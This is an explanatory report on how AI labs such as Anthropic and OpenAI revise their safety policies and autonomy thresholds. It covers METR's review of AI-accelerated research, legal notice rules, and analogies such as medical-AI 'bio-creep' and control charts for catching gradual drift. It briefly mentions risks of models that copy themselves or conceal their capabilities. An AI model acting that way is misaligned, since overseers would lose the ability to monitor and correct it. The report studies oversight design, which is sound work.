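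"Double" means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold a year, which together make a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The baseline is the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research.

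Under this definition, labs can hand over a lot of work to AI without crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI agents, but the agents kept it at the old rate. They would have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic specified in July 2026 that such a case doesn't count, because the trend might continue instead of speeding up.

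METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic applies the threshold and found in May that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

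In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

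METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

METR also published its own study on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

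The main measurement, an index combining models' scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled and that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that share.

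Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

The estimate of 1.97 is below two, and the uncertainty is much larger than the difference, so these figures don't prove that Anthropic misclassified itself in August. But the case shows that classification under a numerical threshold can depend heavily on how the company handles unclear results. Under the EU's rule for doubtful changes to bank models, Anthropic would have had to choose the higher category in August.

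On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, an expected doubling is enough. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

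A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covering such a model omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments. Anthropic's finding was about expected progress, so it is less clear whether any current model counts. If one does, the next heavily redacted report will need an outside review. In August, Anthropic's own classification did not require an outside review, but METR reviewed the section on automated research.

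In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Internal triggers matter more during such a pause because Anthropic will have few public releases to analyse, and any growth in what its own agents may do will come to light mainly through its scheduled reports and its judgements about internal risk.

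## Who is told when a lab changes its own safety policy?

A lab can give its AI agents more autonomy by editing its safety policy, without changing any software. The lab's leaders and directors usually approve the edit, and the public learns of it on the day it takes effect or up to a month later. California requires large developers to publish "material" changes, but the developer initially decides which changes are material and doesn't need permission to make them.

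Suppose a lab's policy requires a person to review all code its agents write. If the lab changes "all code" to "all high-risk code", the agents can then add most of their work without review.

### Who approves an edit?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this procedure to every change, however small, and the company keeps a public log of changes between versions.

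Anthropic promised in the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to update the public text before any change took effect. Since February 2026, it has only had to publish the new text by the day the change takes effect.

OpenAI treats important edits to its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with Californian and EU law, differently from other edits. Various executives and an internal safety group can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents "material" updates to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The framework doesn't define "material" or require the directors to approve an update before it takes effect.

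### California's 30-day rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The section that Counsel Stack reproduces doesn't define "material", but it requires the framework to describe how the developer handles updates, including any criteria that trigger them.

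Notice can therefore come after the change. If the lab in the example relaxed its code review rule on 1 March, it could wait until 31 March to tell anyone outside the lab. It could also redact parts of the new text to protect trade secrets or security, though it would normally have to say what kind of material it had removed and why.

Whether the 30-day rule applies also depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has chosen its Frontier Governance Framework to fill that role, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. A lab might therefore loosen its voluntary policy without changing the document the law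 covers. Both companies publish their voluntary policies anyway, but the rule may not require them to publish every important change.

### The EU's five-day rule

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office unredacted access to framework updates within five business days of confirming them. Each update, material or not, needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Signatories also agree to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate or they aren't following it.

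| Rule | Edits covered | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | All | The public | By the day the edit takes effect |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Material | Directors and the public | Within 30 days for the public |
| California's SB 53 | Material | The public | Within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | All | The AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation |

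The EU's AI Office can therefore see a policy change sooner and in more detail than California requires, but the change doesn't need its approval. The public may see less than the Office. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the publicly available summary of the framework it maintains under the Code.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's 2023 draft of the Preparedness Framework tracked "model autonomy" as one of four kinds of dangerous capability. The April 2025 edition tracks AI self-improvement instead. It lists long-range autonomy and self-replication as research categories, for which OpenAI planned to develop tests but had not set High or Critical thresholds.

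This change could be read as giving autonomy either more or less attention. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their capabilities. But OpenAI no longer had separate thresholds for autonomy in general.

OpenAI also changed its release rules. It had said it wouldn't release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

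OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a "sharper focus" on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Before adjusting its safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It could loosen a safeguard this way without revising the policy again, so the acknowledgement might be the only notice outsiders got.

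*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two editions, praised the new one for covering the risk of misaligned models inside the company. It also argued that the new framework was a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the company had dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this off its list of changes. Adler thought people could reasonably disagree about whether those tests were needed, but he wanted OpenAI to be open about dropping the requirement.

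### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would restrict the release of any model that needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide. If the missing safeguard was security against theft, it would also pause training equally capable models. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent protection.

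The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this with a narrower promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has effective safety measures.

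Anthropic called the new edition a "comprehensive rewrite" and openly explained why it had dropped the older commitment. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Instead, the company would publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it would grade its progress against.

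In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep.

The rewrite also removed the threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Under the old policy, once a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to determine confidently and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The new policy took effect two weeks later.

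Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its new Risk Reports also cover every publicly released model, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. So Anthropic didn't necessarily drop the threshold to avoid the work, but reaching a set level of research ability no longer triggered a specific duty.

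In April, after readers raised questions about the rewrite, Anthropic added a clearer statement that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It used that discretion in the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and hoped to "formalize" them over time. Until Anthropic writes such steps into its policy, it could presumably end them without editing the policy.

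### When is a clarification a substantive change?

Anthropic has repeatedly changed the definition of its threshold for automated AI research, which helps decide when it must get an outside review.

| Edition | Definition | Anthropic's description of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | "Minor updates" |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a comprehensive rewrite |
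| April 2026 | Doubling the pace of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity | A clarification with no significant change in substance |
| July 2026 | As in April, but it doesn't count if AI only prevents a slowdown | A revision after further discussion |

The April and July edits both ruled out readings that would have made the threshold easier to cross. For example, researchers could become twice as productive without AI progress doubling, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic says on its public web page that the April edits didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it says much the same but adds that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intentions.

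Anthropic's reason for the July edit, that steady progress might not speed up, was fair. The edit took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August Risk Report covers. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted a particular result, though it could raise suspicion. Anthropic listed the new definition among the policy changes in the August report, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold anyway.

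Thezvi found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He worried more broadly that a lab whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected labs to act on an obvious danger that technically crosses none of their thresholds. He wanted rules to be much harder to change while a decision under them is pending.

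Another of Anthropic's edits affects autonomy more directly. Under the February 2026 edition, the company had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was "in-scope", a category that automatically included any model it was using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The current 30-day duty applies only if the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed.

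On a plain reading, letting an internal model do research without supervision no longer starts the 30-day clock by itself. The clock would still start if Anthropic concluded that the added autonomy makes the model significantly riskier. Otherwise, the public might have to wait for the next scheduled report. The change avoids repeated analyses of similar models, which is a sensible aim. In the May changelog entry that appears to cover it, Anthropic says only that the update "refines our approach to off-cycle updates".

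Anthropic also changed the comparison it makes for released models. In February, it compared a new model with those in its latest Risk Report. It now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, so the baseline can change between Risk Reports.

### What outside trackers have found

Anthropic keeps old editions of its policy online, so anyone can compare them. It also provides marked-up comparisons for several updates. It lists none for the February rewrite, though so much changed in that update that a comparison might have been of little use.

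Automated trackers can detect edits that a company doesn't announce. ConductAtlas (2026), which compares saved copies of web pages, found that OpenAI had changed its Frontier Governance Framework page between 21 July and 11 August by replacing a link to a featured article. The tracker counted one modified sentence and rated the change low severity.

That rating was right, but the number of sentences changed is a poor measure of a revision's importance. Changing "all the code" to "all high-risk code" would also modify one sentence, and a person would have to recognise that the new wording removed a human check.

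The Midas Project, the watchdog group that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, also monitors companies' published policies. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website safety commitments made to the Biden White House. Anthropic said it still stood by them. The removal was a reason to ask about the commitments, but it didn't prove that the company had abandoned them. Isolated findings like these don't show how often labs loosen their policies without telling anyone.

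### Should loosening a safeguard require earlier notice?

The FDA requires a new submission for most changes to an authorised change control plan. The EBA's draft would require banks to give two months' notice before loosening important model tests, but would usually let them report stricter tests afterwards. SB 53 and the EU Code set the same deadline whether a lab tightens or loosens its framework.

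Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal in its Roadmap less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of goals it has completed or significantly changed, so readers can check whether a goal was weakened. The rule doesn't cover the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy or the company's duties to publish under it.

There is a good case for applying the idea more widely. Loosening a safeguard can cause harm from the first day, and outsiders can't prevent that harm if they learn of the change a month later. Tightening one rarely needs advance scrutiny, and a waiting period could delay an urgent precaution.

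One difficulty is that a single revision can weaken one commitment and strengthen another. In July, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all its regular-clearance staff would see fully unredacted Risk Reports and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The same revision required the company to disclose when it had redacted the public version. A notice rule would have to treat these as separate changes.

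Loosening a rule can also be the right decision. As thezvi points out, if companies could never loosen their rules, they would have to avoid strict ones. Anthropic may have been right, for example, to loosen its testing schedule to every six months in 2024.

Earlier notice wouldn't prevent such corrections. A rule modelled on the EBA's draft could require 30 days' notice before a lab removes a human check, makes a danger threshold harder to reach or narrows a duty to publish. The lab could report stricter safeguards after adopting them, but it would have to treat an edit as loosening if the effect was unclear. Under this rule, Anthropic would probably have had to announce its change to the 30-day duty in advance. Regulators and the company's employees could have objected before the change took effect, although Anthropic could still have gone ahead.

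## Do small changes add up without being caught?

Small changes can add up without being caught if reviewers compare each version only with the previous one. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen with bank models, and in simulations of medical AI it happens even when every new version must pass a statistical test. The evidence from real products and organisations is weaker, and very little of it concerns autonomy.

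### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose a rule requires approval for any change that cuts a measure by at least a fraction *t* of its current value. An organisation can avoid needing approval by cutting slightly less than *t* each time. After *n* such changes, the measure can fall to nearly (1 − *t*)ⁿ of its original value.

The EU's numerical tests for bank models assess each change separately. In its draft revision, the EBA measures each cut in risk-weighted exposure against the exposure "before the change". For the loans a rating system covers, a cut of 15 per cent needs approval and a cut of 5 per cent needs prior notice. The table shows how much of the original exposure would remain after a series of cuts just below each threshold.

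| Number of cuts | Each cut is 14% | Each cut is 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 60.5% |

Four successive cuts of 14 per cent leave 54.7 per cent of the original exposure, but no single cut reaches the approval threshold. Ten cuts of 4.9 per cent leave about 60.5 per cent, and under the numerical test the bank could report all ten afterwards. If the total reduction were measured against the original exposure, the second 14 per cent cut would need approval, because the total would already be 26 per cent. In the series of 4.9 per cent cuts, the second would need prior notice and the fourth would need approval.

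A bank would find this hard to do in practice. Because splitting a material change is banned, the cuts would have to come from different kinds of change made at different times, or from a phased plan lasting more than a year that the supervisor knew about. Some listed changes need approval whatever their size. The supervisor would get two months' notice of each 14 per cent cut, and it can take measures at any time over a reported change. The EBA also points to newer capital rules that set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and for their models' results.

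The group-wide 1.5 per cent test mainly catches changes to large portfolios. A 14 per cent cut reaches that threshold only if the portfolio makes up at least 10.7 per cent of the group's exposure, and a 4.9 per cent cut only if it makes up almost 31 per cent. In the earlier example, small-business loans made up €10 billion of the group's €200 billion exposure. Four 14 per cent cuts to those loans would remove about €4.5 billion, or 2.3 per cent of the group's total, but the largest single cut would be only €1.4 billion, or 0.7 per cent. The group-wide test would miss the series because its baseline also moves after each cut.

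These figures are hypothetical and don't measure how often banks make such a series of changes. Many model changes raise risk-weighted exposure, which would offset some of the cuts.

### Bio-creep in medical AI

Drug researchers have long known about a similar problem, which statisticians call "bio-creep". In a non-inferiority trial, researchers check that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, each can be slightly worse than the last.

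In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, biostatisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same thing could happen with AI that helps diagnose patients. They were responding to an FDA proposal that resembled today's predetermined change control plans. They thought the risk was greater than with drugs because software is quicker and easier to change.

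In the model, a developer proposes a new version of the software at regular intervals. An automatic policy tests it on newly collected patient data and approves or rejects it. The developer may propose any version, including a worse one, and can take earlier results into account.

The simulations use two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. A new version is an acceptable replacement for an old one if it meets both of these conditions:

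- On every measure, new score ≥ old score − *ε*, where *ε* is the permitted margin.
- On at least one measure, new score > old score.

The margin lets a developer accept a small loss on one measure in return for a gain on the other. In the simulations it was 5 percentage points.

To try to cause bio-creep, the researchers had the developer propose versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. If the software starts at 79 per cent on both measures, the first update might lower sensitivity to 76.5 and raise specificity to 80.25. The second would then bring both to 77.75. Each update is an acceptable replacement for the version before it, but the second version is worse than the original on both measures. The developer can repeat the pair of updates indefinitely, and each pair lowers both measures by another 1.25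 points.

The table gives the average results of 50 simulated runs, each with 200 time points. The count of approved versions includes the original.

| Approval policy | Versions approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
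| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| The same comparisons, with a limit on the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version let accuracy fall by about seven points, even though every approved version had passed a test. The other policies kept the loss to about one point.

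A fixed baseline has a different weakness. In a second simulation, the developer's proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original version scored about 70 per cent on both measures. A policy that compared proposals only with that version approved about 43 versions and ended at 75 per cent, because it accepted declines as long as the software was still better than the weak original. A policy that compared proposals with the last approved version approved about four versions and ended at 80 per cent.

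A baseline fixed at the start therefore keeps performance from falling below the original standard but doesn't protect later gains. These results support the FDA's advice to test updates made under a change control plan against both the original device and the last modified version.

### How the stricter policies control errors

The two stricter policies compare a proposed version with every approved version, starting with the oldest. Testing stops if the proposal fails any comparison. This removes the advantage of moving in small steps, because each update must be acceptable compared with the first version as well as the most recent one.

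A test that wrongly passes a bad update 5 per cent of the time will eventually pass some if a developer keeps submitting them. Feng and colleagues therefore give the policy a fixed allowance for error. Each set of tests uses up part of the allowance, and that part becomes available again after a set period. In the simulations, the first policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 time points.

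The second policy also replenishes the allowance when a new version proves better than the previous benchmark. It does not do so for every approval, because a developer could then gain extra allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

The extra protection slows down good updates. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the version in use, approving everything gave an average accuracy of 79 per cent over the period. Comparing with the last approved version gave 77 per cent, and the stricter policies gave 75 to 76 per cent. All of them ended at about 80 per cent. If good updates are common and bad ones rare, the delay could harm patients more than bio-creep would.

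The policies also failed when conditions kept changing. In one test, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The stricter policy approved some of them, and average accuracy fell to about 69 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the original. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the earlier guarantees hold only if the patient data come from the same distribution throughout, and develops policies for data that shift over time.

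Feng and colleagues don't think an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of useful improvement. They suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle updates in between. They designed some of their simulations to produce bio-creep, so the results show how it can arise but not how common it is in real devices. The simulations also cover only software that informs a clinician, not software that decides on treatment.

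### Why a running total finds small shifts sooner

Factories have a similar problem when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment. A standard Shewhart control chart plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the target. The chart finds large faults quickly. But if the average shifts by only one standard deviation, each measurement has about a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes about 44 measurements on average.

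A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead. The operator expresses each measurement as *y*, the number of standard deviations above the target, and updates a running total:

new total = old total + *y* − *k*, or zero if the result is negative

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. While the process is on target, subtracting *k* tends to bring the total back towards zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the total rises by about 0.5 per measurement and passes 5 after about ten measurements. A second total detects downward shifts in the same way.

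*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements before each chart raises an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-point limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative chart detects a one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the single-point limit and gives fewer false alarms. The single-point limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so quality engineers often use both.

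In an example from the same text, a process has a target of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven measurements, its average rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight measurements exceeds the single-point limit of 65, but the cumulative chart raises an alarm at the fifth of them. All eight are above 50, which is strong evidence of a shift when they are added together, though each is weak evidence alone.

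The operator must choose which size of shift matters most. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, setting *k* to half that size gives the fastest possible detection for a given rate of false alarms. A chart tuned to small shifts detects large ones more slowly than a chart tuned to large shifts.

Engineers can also make the chart more sensitive just after an adjustment by starting the total at half the alarm limit. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 measurements to 430. A similar method might suit an AI agent that has just gained a new permission.

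A rule that classifies each change by its own size works like a limit applied to one measurement at a time, so a series of small changes can pass. Control charts are designed for noisy measurements of a process with a known target. They would suit something an operator can count continuously, such as how often staff step in during an agent's work. Detecting the removal of an approval step doesn't require statistics, because the person who removed it knows exactly what changed, but someone still has to assess it together with the earlier changes.

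### Medical devices built on earlier devices

The FDA's 510(k) route provides some evidence from real products. A maker compares its device with an earlier one, called a predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Over many such steps, a device can end up very different from the last ancestor with direct evidence of safety. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traces this process for the da Vinci Si surgical robot.

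They found 50 devices in the robot's ancestry, which went back to 1981. The devices fell under 15 FDA product codes, which group products by intended use and technology. The ancestors included tools for freezing tissue, a surgical sponge and a positioning system classed as an operating table. The robot combined features from several branches of this ancestry, so large jumps in complexity could come from joining familiar parts. This is evidence that the technology changed a great deal, but not that the robot was unsafe.

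Lefkovich and Rothenberg also describe earlier research on a metal-on-metal hip implant. Its maker combined three features, each with a precedent in an existing device. The implant reached the market without clinical testing of the combination and was later recalled because it shed particles. Comparing each feature with its own precedent had not revealed the effect of combining them.

Public evidence about the early devices in these chains can be thin. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. It found no clinical data for any of them in the FDA's public summaries, and six had no summary. The meshes may still have been tested, since the FDA may have seen data that it didn't publish.

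*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked for a link between a device's predicates and later recalls. It began with 156 devices that had Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1 per cent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with a matched group, devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

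*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered a much larger group of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4 per cent had a recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited more predicates also had more recalls, but those that relied on older predicates had slightly fewer. This last result doesn't fit a steady decline in safety as a technology moves away from its origins.

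Both studies provide better evidence that devices inherit faults than that small changes add up. A new device may simply copy a dangerous feature from its predicate. Neither study tested whether devices that differed more from their original ancestor had worse safety records.

### More modifications, more recalls

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) addresses repeated changes to one product more directly. It covers 373 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019, and 10,776 later modifications that the agency also approved. Ninety-seven of the devices were recalled. After adjusting for device type and the number of modifications in the riskiest category, the researchers found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall (95 per cent confidence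 interval 15 to 44 per cent). For the most serious recalls, the increase was 32 per cent.

About 61 per cent of the design changes went through a route meant for minor ones. Problems with device design were the most common cause of recalls, accounting for 29 per cent of them and more than half of the most serious ones. This could mean that makers or the FDA underrated some design changes, but the data usually don't show which modification, if any, caused a recall.

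Sprint Fidelis and Riata, two types of heart defibrillator wire that Dubin and colleagues mention, both reached the market as modifications of devices approved in the mid-1990s. By 2012, each of those original devices had been modified at least 80 times. The wires were recalled in 2007 and 2011, after doctors had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients and investigators had linked them to multiple deaths.

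The study can't prove that modifications cause recalls. A widely used device may have more modifications and more chances for someone to discover a fault. Makers also sometimes modify a device because it already has problems. About two-thirds of the modifications concerned manufacturing processes, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the design changed much.

Recall rates are also a poor guide to how well a review process works. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.74 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, even though they face stricter review. This is probably because devices that need full approval are more dangerous to begin with. Comparing recall rates without adjusting for this would wrongly suggest that strict review makes products less safe.

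The FDA had cleared or approved the recorded steps in all of these chains. Reporting each change to the regulator doesn't by itself prevent drift if the regulator judges each one against a recent version.

### When warning signs become normal

Organisations can also loosen their standards without formally changing a product. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty and other fixes. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

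NASA's baseline also moved, because the agency judged new damage partly by what it had accepted on previous flights. Each successful launch therefore made the next departure from the original standard look smaller. When engineers warned about launching Challenger in cold weather, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that each decision to launch made sense to the people making it, and she doesn't describe these decisions as deliberate rule-breaking. The shuttle was still experimental and had faults in many parts on every mission, so O-ring damage didn't stand out as a sign of danger.

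NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, found a similar history. Foam may have come off on every mission, and foam from one part of the tank had come off on 10 per cent of the flights with visible evidence. This second case supports Vaughan's theory but doesn't independently confirm it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

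The safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses the broader term "drift into failure". In *Why we need new accident models*, he argues that this drift accounts for much of the remaining risk in aerospace, which is otherwise very safe. Standard accident models attribute accidents to something that broke or someone who made a mistake, so they are poorly suited to explaining or predicting a gradual decline. A change form that covers only whether a new component works has much the same limitation.

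These ideas are easier to apply after an accident than before one. *Normalization of deviance* (2025), a blog post on quality management, warns that people who know how a disaster ended tend to think the danger was obvious all along, but accepts that sometimes it was. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in healthcare, notes that people identify early warning signs after major accidents. Researchers studied the famous cases because they ended badly, so these cases don't show how many organisations relaxed a rule in small steps and had no accident.

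Departing from a procedure isn't always a mistake. *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that rules for complex work are always incomplete, so people must sometimes depart from them. Some loosening is also a sensible response to experience. Users of Claude Code who switch on automatic approval after hundreds of sessions may have become complacent, or may have learned which tasks the agent handles well. The trend looks the same in both cases, and only evidence about errors could distinguish them.

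### How growth in autonomy differs

Most of this evidence is about performance or safety getting worse, but an increase in autonomy may be the purpose of a change and can be worthwhile. If a retailer lets a refund agent handle more cases alone, a rising total doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong, but it may mean that the original approval no longer covers what the agent does.

Performance tests can also miss an increase in autonomy completely. If a hospital let its software order treatments without a clinician's confirmation, tests under even the strictest policy in the bio-creep simulations would show no decline in performance, because those policies measure how often the software is right, not the consequences of its errors.

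Growth in autonomy should in one respect be easier to track than changes in accuracy. Researchers must estimate accuracy from a sample of patients, whereas a company can record exactly which permissions an agent has and which of its actions need approval, then compare today's list with the original without a statistical test. The list wouldn't show informal changes, such as staff who still click "approve" but no longer read what they are approving.

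When autonomy is measured by a number with no natural upper limit, small increases can add up without review if each is compared only with the previous value. For example, if a company reviews only increases of 10 per cent or more in an agent's spending limit, a manager could raise a €100 limit by 9 per cent every month. After a year, the limit would be about €281.

Changes to different settings can also multiply. Suppose a company gives its refund agent 30 per cent more cases, raises the share it decides alone from 50 to 65 per cent, and increases the maximum refund by 30 per cent. Each setting rises by 30 per cent, but the most the agent could pay out without a person's approval would be 2.2 times as high as before (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). If three teams filed the changes separately, each form would show a 30 per cent increase, and even comparing each setting with its original value would miss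 the combined effect.

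## Which thresholds would catch gradual growth in autonomy?

Two rules together would catch most gradual growth in an AI agent's autonomy. The first limits the total change since the last outside review, so a series of small increases of the same kind would eventually trigger a new one. The second requires review for a short list of changes, whatever their size, to catch new powers that wouldn't show up in a percentage. Neither rule works when autonomy grows without anyone recording a change, so approval should also expire after a set time.

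These rules exist separately in aviation, medicine, banking and nuclear power, but there is little evidence of how they would work together on AI agents.

### Testing the rules on the refund agent

In the earlier example, the share of refunds that a retailer's agent decided alone rose from zero to 95 per cent in five monthly steps. The first four steps added 20 percentage points each, and the third also let the agent edit customers' payment details. The limits in this table are invented.

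| Rule | Changes that need a notice or review |
|---|---|
| 25 points or more above the previous version | None |
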